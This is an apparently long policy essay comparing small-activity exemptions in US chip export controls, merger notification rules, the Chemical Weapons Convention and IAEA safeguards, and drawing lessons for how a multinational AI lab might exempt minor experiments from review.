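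In a joint lab, a procedure like this would belong in the approval tier, despite its name, because work could not start until someone had answered. The wording of the 2025 rule supports this reading, since BIS hoped for a greater share of notifications "being approved" in the initial review. The procedure is still less demanding for an exporter than a licence application, because the deadline is short and BIS mostly has to decide whether the sale needs a fuller review. If BIS refuses, the exporter has to use the ordinary licence process. In the 2024 rule, BIS classed these chips as "less sensitive" and provided for case-by-case review of such applications, while data-centre chips in the stricter category faced a presumption of denial.

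One notice can cover many shipments of the same item to the same end user, as long as they stay within the quantity and value the exporter stated, which may be estimates of future sales. A joint lab could do the same for the three-day fine-tuning job. A team would file one notice for a series of similar jobs on one model, with a ceiling on their combined computing, and file again only if the jobs exceeded that ceiling.

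The notice exception dates from October 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip limits. BIS later said it wanted a chance to evaluate the national security risk of chips in this range. A law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), described them as a "gray zone" of chips that stay under the new density limit but may defeat its purpose, and said they could face licensing later. A notice tier is sensible here because makers respond to a numerical limit by designing products that fall just under it, and the regulator can learn from notices what those products are and who is buying them.

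By January 2025 BIS had made its review more specific. Reviewers would check whether the buyer had military or intelligence ties, whether the chip's TPP exceeded 2,800 or its memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 gigabytes per second, and whether the buyer would combine the chips into a cluster. Exporters would also have to list every notice and licence approved for that buyer in the previous twelve months. It is unclear whether these additions outlasted the rule that introduced them.

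### Allowances for small orders and reports after the event

That rule, known as the AI Diffusion rule, would have required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but it also included an exception for small orders, called Low Processing Performance. Under the exception, a buyer outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s.

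The cap applied to the total a buyer received under the exception from all exporters, so ten orders from ten suppliers would count toward the same cap. The buyer had to certify before each order that it would stay under the cap, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days after shipping. BIS also wanted a report of shipments above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) and notice from any buyer that reached the cap.

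BIS applied the cap to each entity that owned chips, so a company with several subsidiaries might have claimed several allowances. Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS combined the chips of parents and subsidiaries when it limited how much computing power large trusted companies could place abroad. A joint lab that capped computing by team would have the same problem as the per-entity cap, since management can quickly create new teams. A cap by model or by project leader would be harder to evade.

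The small-order exception was never properly tested. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion rule, but days before the deadline the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, because the department had announced its rescission but not completed it. BIS has since formally rescinded the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the small-order exception. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) does not list the two exceptions in section 740.8 among those removed.

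The new rule controls remote access to chips, in which a customer rents computing power in someone else's data centre. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. "Linked" data centres that pool their work count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting capacity between them.

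The licence requirement also does not apply to computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that the definition leaves out any system that generates new content. A similarly narrow definition and compulsory report could help a joint lab exempt a kind of work while keeping track of it. Outside that control, American-owned recipients in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, need no licence as long as suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

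Export rules for encryption rely even more on reports filed after export. Under section 740.17, a company can classify many ordinary encryption products itself, start exporting them, and send BIS a list by 1 February of those it classified and exported the previous year. For more sensitive products, it must submit a classification request and wait 30 days, and some of those products also require sales reports twice a year. The yearly list works because BIS has decades of experience with encryption and has judged that a year's delay does little harm. A joint lab could make the same judgment about routine interpretability studies on old models, but hardly about fine-tuning that might produce a new ability to attack software.

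Officials remain interested in tiers based on quantity. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* described a draft rule, withdrawn in March 2026, that called for accelerated approval for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, pre-authorisation for medium-sized installations, and talks between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more.

### Two ways to fall outside the regulations

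The de minimis rule in section 734.4 helps answer the exporter's first question, whether the regulations cover the item at all, for foreign-made products with American parts. For most destinations, such a product falls outside the regulations if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few countries, including Iran and North Korea. For some sensitive goods, any controlled American content brings the product under the regulations.

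The de minimis rule depends on the share of American content in a foreign-made product, not the value of the shipment. A $1 billion shipment of foreign servers with 24 per cent American content could be outside the regulations, while a single $10,000 server with 26 per cent could be inside them. Under a BIS rule of November 2026, companies may not rely on the de minimis rule if they know that a foreign-made product containing AI chips will go to a data centre that needs a licence.

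A percentage of this kind would be a poor test of whether an experiment is small. It might help decide when something built outside the joint lab with the lab's technology should remain under the lab's rules, though the choice of denominator would still matter. If the share were measured by computing, a lightly fine-tuned version of the lab's model would count as almost entirely the lab's content, however much its abilities had changed, because light fine-tuning adds very little to the computing that went into the original.

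The results of fundamental research are also outside the regulations, under section 734.8. The exclusion covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics, provided the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions on the results for commercial or national security reasons. Any controlled equipment or technology used in the research remains under the regulations.

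Intention to publish is a workable test for universities because they normally publish their research and secrecy agreements are easy to recognise. BIS followed similar reasoning in the Diffusion rule, which controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but not weights that anyone could download. The November 2026 rule abolished that control. For a joint AI lab, the test would often misclassify research. The search for the adding circuit would qualify if the two researchers planned a paper, but so would a method for making a model better at breaking into networks, even though publication would spread the method further.

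The exclusion might also apply to the lab directly. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If the lab were there, and its governments insisted on reviewing papers for security before publication, much of its work would probably fall outside the exclusion. Its foreign staff could then need licences, or a licence exception, for controlled technology that their American colleagues use freely. Unless the founding treaty or national legislation dealt with this, an experiment that the lab had exempted might still need the American government's permission.

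### How governments take a freedom back

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rules. By its published specifications, the H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just short of both routes into the milder category, which begin at a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3.2. It was therefore never in the notice tier, and Nvidia could sell it to ordinary commercial buyers in China without a licence or a notice.

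On 9 April 2025, Nvidia reported to the US securities regulator, the government told the company that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. The requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, and later recorded $4.5 billion.

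BIS had drawn its line with two measures that did not cover memory bandwidth, which made the H20 attractive. Bandwidth matters greatly when a trained model is answering questions, and the H20's is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, four times the level that BIS had begun to ask about in January. But BIS asked about bandwidth only on the notice form, and nobody had to file one for the H20. A joint lab that set its reporting line by FLOP alone would similarly miss important techniques that need little compute.

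The government could act quickly because it can tell a single company that a particular item needs a licence, without first changing the published rules. WilmerHale noted that the November 2026 rule includes another power of this kind. Such a power resembles a call-in power, except that it applies to future shipments of a product instead of one case under review. These orders harm whoever relied on the old rule, and companies that expect them may avoid investing in products close to the control threshold.

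BIS has been more lenient in its general rules. The Diffusion rule would have let shipments already in transit on 15 May 2025 be completed by 16 June. The November 2026 rule gave goods in transit 30 days, and gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. Under that rule, switching a data centre from a permitted use to a restricted one also counts as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the chips arrived lawfully and have not moved.

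Withdrawal can be partial, and BIS can reverse it. BIS was issuing H20 licences by August 2025, and in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. An unclear withdrawal also causes trouble. The Diffusion rule was law but went unenforced for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS then had to issue guidance confirming that an older licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied.

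### What a joint lab could borrow

The order of the four questions would also work well for a multinational lab. A founding treaty could list a few actions, such as copying frontier weights to an outside site, that no later exemption from the council or management could cover. It could also set out what happens to work in progress when an exemption ends. A team might have a few days to finish a harmless run, but the council could still stop a dangerous one at once.

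A joint lab would need a much shorter waiting period than 25 days, which is about eight times as long as the three-day fine-tuning job would take. BIS needs the time partly because exporters are outsiders. It learns about a sale from the seller's form and data sheet, has to consult other departments about a buyer it may never have heard of, and often has little ability to check what happens to the chips afterwards. A joint lab's governments could read the job logs themselves, so they would need fewer facts from the researchers, although their delegates would still depend on the lab's staff to explain the logs.

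Experiments are also much harder to count than shipments. A chip's TPP is known before it leaves the factory, each chip has one owner, and a purchase order and a customs filing record its sale and shipment. An experiment has no fixed boundary, since researchers can stop a run, change it and start again, and nobody knows its result in advance. A yearly cap per recipient works for chips because a buyer with 1,700 H100s can use only those chips, whereas one team's discovery can improve every model in the lab.

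A joint lab could correct a mistaken exemption more easily than an export agency can. BIS could stop further H20 sales, but it could not recall the chips already in China. A lab that keeps its models on its own computers can lock a model or end a run the same day, so it has reason to accept a wider exempt tier than an export agency could. The lab loses this advantage once weights leave its computers, and it never has it with ideas, which visiting researchers take home.

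## What happened when merger rules stopped requiring notice of small deals?

Merger control provides better evidence about exemptions than export control does, because economists could compare how companies behaved before and after the United States sharply raised its reporting threshold. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to tell the government about large mergers before completing them. In 2001 an amendment raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million. Smaller deals still had to comply with antitrust law, which forbids mergers that substantially reduce competition, but companies no longer had to notify the authorities.

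### File, then wait

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice enforce the merger rules. Before 1976 they could challenge a harmful merger only if they found out about it. Some rivals therefore merged quietly and combined their operations quickly, to make it hard for a court to separate them later. One government challenge, to a gas company's purchase of its only potential rival, lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times (Stapp 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*).

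Under the Act, the parties to a reportable deal notify both agencies and wait, normally for 30 days. As Aggarwal and Baxamusa explained in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, the agencies can let the period run out, end it early, or extend it by asking for more information. If they object, they can negotiate changes or sue to block the deal. If they do nothing, the parties may go ahead. In 2020 the agencies received 1,637 reports and investigated 169 of the deals. The equivalent in a joint lab would be a notification tier with a waiting period, after which work could proceed unless a government had objected.

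The notification threshold rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* (2026). Deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million are reportable only if the parties are also large enough, according to Jenner & Block's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Threshold*. The FTC adjusts the figures every year in line with gross national product, so the exempt category usually grows without anyone judging that larger deals have become harmless.

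An exempt deal does not go through review, but the agencies may still investigate it and challenge it in court, even after completion. The Act forbids companies to structure a deal to avoid filing. The economist Thomas Wollmann, in an early version of his work on the subject, *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020, revised 2021), put the penalty for wilful avoidance at more than $42,000 a day. Congress exempted small deals because legislators believed only very large mergers could do enough harm to deserve scrutiny.

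### The 2001 experiment

Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) tested that belief on more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes over time among deals large enough to be reportable throughout with changes among smaller deals that companies had to report only before 2001. A stock-market boom or a recession would affect both groups, so a change that appeared only among the smaller deals probably came from the amendment.

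He then split each group by whether the buyer and the target shared a four-digit industry code, and counted the deals where they did as mergers between competitors. Other mergers seldom reduce competition, so the companies involved had less reason to fear the agencies, and the amendment should have affected them less. His main estimate is how much mergers between competitors rose relative to other mergers among the newly exempt deals, minus the corresponding relative rise among the deals that stayed reportable.

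Merger reports to the agencies fell by 70 percent, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell by about 90 percent, to almost none. Mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 a year and estimates that the companies bought in these extra mergers produced $50 billion to $61 billion of output over ten years. The result barely changed when he left out software companies or deals above $150 million.

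The rise was too large to consist only of deals that the agencies would otherwise have stopped. According to the appendix, the two agencies together took about 46 formal actions a year against mergers of all sizes. Most of the 324 extra mergers must therefore have been deals that companies would not have attempted, or would have attempted differently, if notice had been required. Economists call this effect of a notice requirement deterrence. It also saves the agencies the work of reviewing mergers that companies decide not to propose.

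The exemption also seems to have reduced what the agencies could learn from sources other than notices. They can read about an unreported deal in the press, so lawyers cautioned clients that an announcement might attract attention. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) examines a larger sample of 123,000 deals, about 60 percent of which had no published price. Before 2001, the number of deals without a published price rose and fell with the number that had one. By 2011, the number without a price had grown nearly 50 percent more than the number with one. Including the deals without a published price raised Wollmann's estimate of the output involved in all exempt mergers between competitors after 2001 from $273 billion to $658 billion, though that total includes mergers that would have happened anyway.

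### Did the extra mergers do harm?

Stapp called the method solid but argued that a rise in mergers does not prove a loss of competition. Industry codes are much broader than the markets that courts consider, so two companies can share a code without competing for customers. He cited a review of 80 cartel prosecutions, in 52 of which the four-digit industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market. Some of the extra mergers may also have been useful ones that companies had previously avoided because of the cost and uncertainty of filing or the fear of a mistaken challenge.

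He also doubted that the data could reveal a change in enforcement. The agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before the amendment and 9 a year after it, too few for a reliable comparison, and press charts showed total enforcement rising slightly after 2001. The totals are weak evidence about exempt deals because they include large mergers that companies still had to report. But Wollmann had already conceded the point about harm, since he could not weigh the damage from extra mergers against the benefits of a higher threshold in his 2019 paper. Those benefits include less paperwork and more time for the agencies to pursue other cases.

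He studied whether such deals do harm by looking at American dialysis clinics, which treat people whose kidneys have failed. Patients need several treatments a week, so they choose a clinic near home. Because a clinic may be worth only $3–5 million, a purchase far below the reporting threshold can leave one company owning every clinic in a town. Medicare, the public health insurance programme, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality, and a loss of competition should be visible in patients' health.

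Wollmann's summary of the finished study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, only half of them reportable. He measured how much each purchase changed the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard index of market concentration. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' market shares in percent. If two of ten equal companies merge, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points, but if there are only three equal companies, it rises by about 2,200.

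The FTC rarely intervened in reportable purchases that would hardly change the index, but it forced the sale of the clinic in nearly 90 percent of those that would have created a highly concentrated market. It almost never intervened in exempt purchases, even when one company would own every clinic in the area. After exempt purchases that raised the index by more than about 500 points, the share of patients who survived the year fell 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the share admitted to hospital rose 4 points from 64 percent. The 2021 version of the study found no relationship between concentration and quality among reportable purchases, presumably because the FTC had already removed the harmful ones. This makes it harder to blame the decline on something common to all clinic sales.

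Wollmann then built a model of how patients choose clinics, how owners choose quality and how the FTC responds, and used it to estimate what would have happened if every purchase had been reportable. He assumed exempt purchases would have faced the same enforcement rates as reportable ones, and converted the lives saved into money. The estimated benefits were about $2.1 billion, and the extra cost to the agency was $10 million. He left out the companies' costs of filing and waiting. Those costs would have to be enormous to reverse the result for dialysis, but in a joint lab the time researchers lose to filing and waiting is the main argument for an exempt tier.

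The result was different for hospitals. Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum's *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (2023) examines 558 hospital mergers between 2009 and 2016, using FTC records of which ones the parties had reported. Prices rose by about 5 percent on average, and the researchers found no evidence of larger rises after unreported mergers. They suggested that insurers, who pay the hospitals' bills, or others may have alerted the agencies to worrying mergers whether or not the parties reported them. An exemption may therefore do less damage where someone well informed has a reason to complain. But the study covered only mergers that went ahead under the rules of the time, so it could not measure how many more hospitals would have tried to merge under different rules.

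Two papers for the Act's anniversary study the 2001 change over a longer period. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) links it to more acquisitions within the same industry and more serial acquisitions, in which one company buys many others, particularly in services. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty: Acquisition Patterns and Industry Dynamics* compares more and less affected industries over the following two decades and reports a shift towards larger deals, deals within an industry and repeat buyers, with sharply different responses in service and goods-producing industries. The shift towards deals within an industry agrees with Wollmann's finding. The shift towards larger deals fits less easily with the idea that companies mainly exploited the exemption, although records of small deals are incomplete when companies keep prices private. Both papers describe associations, so other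 changes in the affected industries may explain part of the pattern.

### Deals that stop just short of the line

Companies can respond to a threshold by doing more small deals or by making a deal look smaller. The second response is hard to detect because negotiators like round numbers. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, compared with between 5 and 10 in each of the $100,000 intervals he checked on either side, and decided that he could not use the threshold itself as a test.

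In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart avoided this problem by using the annual adjustments to the notification threshold. They examined US deals from 2001 to 2019 and found more than expected just below the threshold. When the threshold moved, the cluster moved with it, which a preference for round numbers cannot explain. They found no such cluster below the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which are exempt at any size.

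They also described the contracts that make this possible. Buyers of private companies more often agreed to earnouts, payments that depend on the target's later performance, and managers have some freedom in valuing these on the day of the deal. Buyers also paid a lower price and compensated the sellers in other ways, such as by keeping the target's chief executive or paying entirely in cash. After such deals, rivals' share prices rose, as one would expect if competition had weakened, and retail data showed higher prices for rivals' products. The Act's ban on avoidance evidently did not stop the practice. Earnouts also have legitimate uses, so an agency would struggle to prove what one was for.

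Aggarwal and Baxamusa avoided this kind of manipulation by studying publicly traded targets, whose value everyone can see. They found no cluster of deals below the threshold. Yet after exempt deals, the merged companies cut research spending, patenting and investment by more than companies whose deals were just large enough to report. The difference held when they compared only deals within $10 million of the threshold, and rivals also cut back. Companies seem to have behaved differently once exempt, even though they had made no effort to qualify.

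In the same study, the effect was weaker when a buyer had already been through a review for an earlier, larger deal. Aggarwal and Baxamusa attribute this to agencies watching a company more closely once they know it. The FTC used a similar idea in 2021, when it restored a policy of requiring companies that had pursued anticompetitive mergers to seek prior approval for later deals in the same markets for at least ten years. A joint lab could temporarily move a team that had misdescribed a project out of the exempt tier, without changing the rules for everyone else.

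Whether a deal must be reported also depends on how the authority calculates its size. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to list their acquisitions from the previous decade, and they disclosed more than 1,000 that they had not reported. According to Wollmann, many would have been reportable if the threshold had counted debt and deferred payments to sellers.

### Europe's quick lane

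In the European Union, by contrast, companies must notify the European Commission of deals above its thresholds and may not complete them before it decides. In a joint lab, this would be an approval tier. But most cases go through a simplified procedure, which in practice works as a middle tier between full review and none.

Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2025) explain in *Merger Control 2025* that a deal can qualify for the European Commission's simplified procedure if the companies do not operate in the same market or in neighbouring parts of a supply chain, or if their market shares are low. Joint ventures with under €100 million of sales or assets in Europe can also qualify. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Simplifies Merger Control Procedure* describes a "flexibility clause" that lets the Commission admit some cases just outside the criteria. Most of the saving comes before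 the formal filing, when companies discuss a draft with officials. *Merger Control 2026* estimates that this stage takes a week or two for simple cases and can take many months for complex ones.

In 2025 the Commission received 384 merger notifications and adopted 325 decisions, 88 percent of them under the simplified procedure, according to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission reports on rigorous enforcement of its policy* gives nearly the same simplified share for the year before, 351 of 398 approvals. In 2025 the Commission approved 97 percent without conditions, attached commitments to nine and prohibited none.

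These figures show that an authority can require consent for every case within its scope and still deal with nearly nine in ten quickly. We can't tell from them whether the quick decisions were right, because the Commission's approval rate would look the same if it had missed some harmful mergers. In the United States, Brand and colleagues studied hospital mergers that were not investigated in detail, and found larger price rises where the agencies had ended the waiting period early than where they had let it run. The agencies seem to have been more likely to give big hospital systems an early answer. Reviewers at a joint lab might be similarly lenient towards its most respected teams.

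The European criteria suit a joint lab better than the American ones in one respect, in that they sort cases mainly by likely effect on competition, while the HSR Act sorts them mainly by price. A $4 million purchase can create a monopoly in a town with two clinics. Similarly, the amount of computing the three-day fine-tuning job uses is a poor guide to what it might do. The lab could quickly approve jobs on models that the council has already assessed, unless the training data concern a listed subject such as attacking software. But researchers often cannot predict what training will do, whereas companies can usually estimate their market shares before a merger.

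### Would researchers behave like companies?

A company that buys its rival can raise prices, and merger review threatens that profit. Salaried scientists have no such profit to protect. But under Forethought's plan, a contractor paid for progress would have commercial reasons to keep work out of review.

Removing shareholders may not be enough either, because institutions with a public purpose also want money, growth and standing. In the 1990s American courts accepted the argument that non-profit hospitals would not use market power against the communities they served. Brand and colleagues report that the FTC then studied completed mergers and found that in some cases non-profit hospitals had negotiated higher prices.

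In a joint lab, the most common pressure is probably speed. Under the MIRI draft's limits, the three-day job on 100 chips would need approval, which could take weeks from a council that met quarterly. A three-day job on 38 chips would fall just below the threshold and could start that afternoon. The team would not have lied, and the smaller job might be good enough, but nobody would have reviewed what it did to the model. Over a year, the lab's jobs might cluster just under the threshold, as American deals did.

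Prestige would probably affect what researchers disclose more than how large they make their projects. A team hoping to be first with a result has reason to describe its work vaguely to colleagues from other countries, and an exemption lets it say nothing. Something similar happened to merger prices after 2001.

National interest is the closest parallel to profit, because a government may gain directly from other members' ignorance. A member that wanted a model good at breaking into networks might encourage its own nationals on the staff to keep the work in small exempt projects. The FTC has no stake in the mergers it reviews, but the governments on a joint lab's council would review projects and also have the most to gain from avoiding review. One member's assurance that a project is minor should therefore not be enough to exempt it.

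None of the merger studies covers researchers, so the size of any such effect in a lab is a guess. A joint lab could measure it from its own job logs. Staff could repeat Kepler and colleagues' test by counting jobs just below the threshold and checking whether the cluster moves when the council changes the threshold. When the council exempts a new category of work, staff could also compare that category with work that stayed reportable, as Wollmann did. Both tests require the lab to log the size and purpose of exempt work, even if nobody reads the individual entries.

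The evidence also doesn't show how much of a burden a joint lab needs to impose. HSR filings combine a report with a waiting period, so the studies cannot separate the effect of being seen from the effect of having to wait. Wollmann believes the agencies lack timely information, and suggests a simpler form of disclosure for small deals. If he is right, a two-line notice filed when a job starts might deter most of what a 30-day wait would deter, while burdening researchers far less. That would work only if the people receiving the notices could still stop the job.

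## How do nuclear, chemical and biosafety rules treat small experiments?

Unlike merger rules, rules on dangerous chemicals, nuclear material and altered organisms apply directly to scientists, and each set of rules lets some small experiments start without prior consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines "small" mainly by weight, nuclear safeguards by the material's type and weight, and American biosafety rules by how dangerous the organism is.

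### A hundred grams a year

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that member states comply. The Convention's strictest controls apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. These have few peaceful uses, but some researchers need them, for example to develop antidotes, so Part VI of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows limited amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

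A state may hold at most 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for these purposes at any time, and may acquire at most 1 tonne a year. The Annex also limits where anyone can make them:

- Each state may have a "single small-scale facility", with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each.
- One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks.
- Further facilities may each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.
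- Laboratories may each make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, without declarations or inspections.

The state must approve every facility above the 100-gram level. It must also send the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before a new facility opens, a production forecast before each year and a report after it. Inspectors check that the facility makes only the declared chemicals and that the quantities match the stated need. The state must agree inspection procedures with the OPCW before a new facility begins operating, but the OPCW doesn't vote on individual experiments. In a joint lab's terms, these facilities need approval from their own government and, for the most part, only notification to everyone else.

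Laboratories that make less than 100 grams are exempt only from declaration and inspection. They still need a permitted purpose and a quantity they can justify, and what they make counts towards the state's 1-tonne limit. Protective work doesn't qualify for the exemption, so a laboratory that wants 5 grams of nerve agent to test a gas mask has to get it from an approved and declared facility. The Annex gives no reason, but a state could probably hide weapons work most easily in a defence programme.

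The 100-gram limit covers a facility's total output for the year, so a laboratory that made 10 grams a week would lose its exemption in the tenth week. The limit doesn't combine the output of different laboratories, but it would take 10,000 of them, each making just under 100 grams, to approach the national cap. Since none of them would have to declare anything, only their own government could add up their output.

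A hundred grams of nerve agent could kill many people, but the exemption makes sense because the Convention mainly aims to prevent arsenals, which armies measured in tonnes. A joint lab's governments would likewise have to decide what they are trying to prevent. A limit that would stop a member from secretly building a rival to the frontier model might do nothing about a small model that helps criminals hack into hospitals.

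According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the Schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. A chemist who invents a new poison may therefore have nothing to declare, but the Chemical Weapons Convention still bans its use as a weapon.

### Five milligrams of shellfish toxin

Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border. The rule has no minimum quantity, so it covers even laboratories handling less than 100 grams. Schedule 1 includes saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish and can paralyse people who eat them. Laboratories use tiny samples of it to test shellfish, and under the original rule a vial holding a few milligrams needed the same 30 days' notice as a kilogram of sarin.

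The member states later added paragraph 5bis, which covers transfers of 5 milligrams of saxitoxin or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. Governments now have to notify the OPCW of these only by the time of the transfer, instead of 30 days before. The Annex doesn't explain the change, but the 30-day rule had probably proved impractical. A month is a long time to wait for a diagnostic sample, and an inspector would learn little from advance warning of so small a shipment.

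The amendment shortened the notice period but still requires notice. States also still report the transfers in their annual declarations, so the OPCW can add them up. The shorter period applies to only one chemical, up to a maximum amount and for one kind of purpose. A transfer of 8 milligrams to a hospital, or of 2 milligrams for basic research, would still need 30 days' notice.

National rules can be stricter than the treaty. BIS's *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals* requires American importers to give 45 days' notice of Schedule 1 chemicals, or 3 days' for these small saxitoxin shipments. The extra time presumably lets the government notify the OPCW before its own deadline.

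A joint lab could run into the same problem if it set one notice period for all work on its strongest models. Two weeks' notice might suit a new training run, but it would delay an evaluation that staff need because a model has just behaved strangely. The council could let such evaluations start as soon as management files the notice, provided they use no more than a fixed amount of computing.

### Nuclear research that uses no nuclear material

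Countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They report their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. South Korea's safeguards agreement, published by the IAEA as *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (1976), allows the government to request exemptions for small amounts. Because these exemptions are not automatic, unlike the 100-gram rule for chemicals, the IAEA knows about the material before it stops tracking it closely.

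The general exemption has a cap for the whole country. For example, it covers up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium but only 1 kilogram of "special fissionable material", which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7 percent in natural uranium. How much enriched uranium counts towards the kilogram depends on its enrichment. At 20 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the enrichment, so 100 grams at 50 percent count as 50 grams. Below 20 percent, the weight is multiplied by five times the square of the enrichment, so 100 grams at 10 percent count as 5 grams. The two formulas give the same result at 20 percent, so the amount counted does not drop suddenly just below that level.

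A system that tracks material can miss research that uses none, such as work on a centrifuge that has never held uranium. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), the template for agreements known as Additional Protocols, fills part of this gap. Article 2 requires a state to declare the location and a general description of nuclear fuel cycle research and development that involves no nuclear material, if the state funds, authorises or controls it. For private research, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information, but only for the most sensitive subjects, including enrichment and the reprocessing of used fuel.

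These declarations are a light form of notification. States update them by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, so a project that began in January could go unreported for more than sixteen months. States must also give the IAEA their approved plans for the next ten years, which provides some advance warning of official programmes. The IAEA is not allowed to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", but it can ask about inconsistencies and visit selected sites, normally with 24 hours' notice.

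Article 18 defines the research that states must declare. It covers the development of processes or systems for activities such as enriching uranium, making fuel, building reactors and reprocessing. It excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" and work on medical and agricultural applications, health effects and better maintenance. The protocol doesn't define "basic". A physicist who measures how uranium atoms absorb laser light could call the work basic science, but an engineer could use the same measurements to design an enrichment plant. Governments would have to decide whether to declare such work.

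The protocol also narrows the older exemption for small amounts. States must tell the IAEA how much exempted material they have, where it is and what they use it for, but they still don't have to account for it in detail.

### Two hundred milligrams in Daejeon

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, along with its first declaration under the protocol, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium in 2000. They used lasers to pick out uranium-235 atoms in a vapour, a method the institute was developing to separate the isotopes of other metals, such as gadolinium.

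The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal, which South Korea had made and never declared. They produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2 percent and a maximum of 77 percent. The Los Angeles Times (2004) noted that weapons usually contain uranium enriched to between 80 and 90 percent.

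The 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to 10.2 percent count as about 10 milligrams under the exemption formula, a hundred-thousandth of the national allowance. But South Korea had not asked for an exemption, and an exemption for the material might not have covered the experiment. Some of the institute's earlier tests had used depleted uranium that the IAEA had exempted, and the agency still found that the government should have reported the material, declared the facilities and described their design.

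The IAEA had been suspicious for some time. It asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Inspectors visited in March 2004, after the protocol took effect, but could not take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of past work. South Korea still maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. The government later said that it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004, that only the institute's president had authorised them, and that about 14 scientists had taken part.

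The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the South Korean institute thought it could conceal the experiments because it had enriched so little uranium. This is an inference, and the IAEA did not reach a conclusion about the South Korean institute's motives.

Inspectors also uncovered an older case. In 1982 scientists at a research reactor in Seoul dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea estimated that the solution held less than 40 milligrams of plutonium. In 1983 it reported the assembly to the IAEA as discarded and unirradiated. The IAEA found traces of plutonium in samples from 1997, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004. It said that the scientists had acted solely out of scientific interest. If so, people with no profit at stake also hid a small experiment, which bears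 on the question that the merger studies left open.

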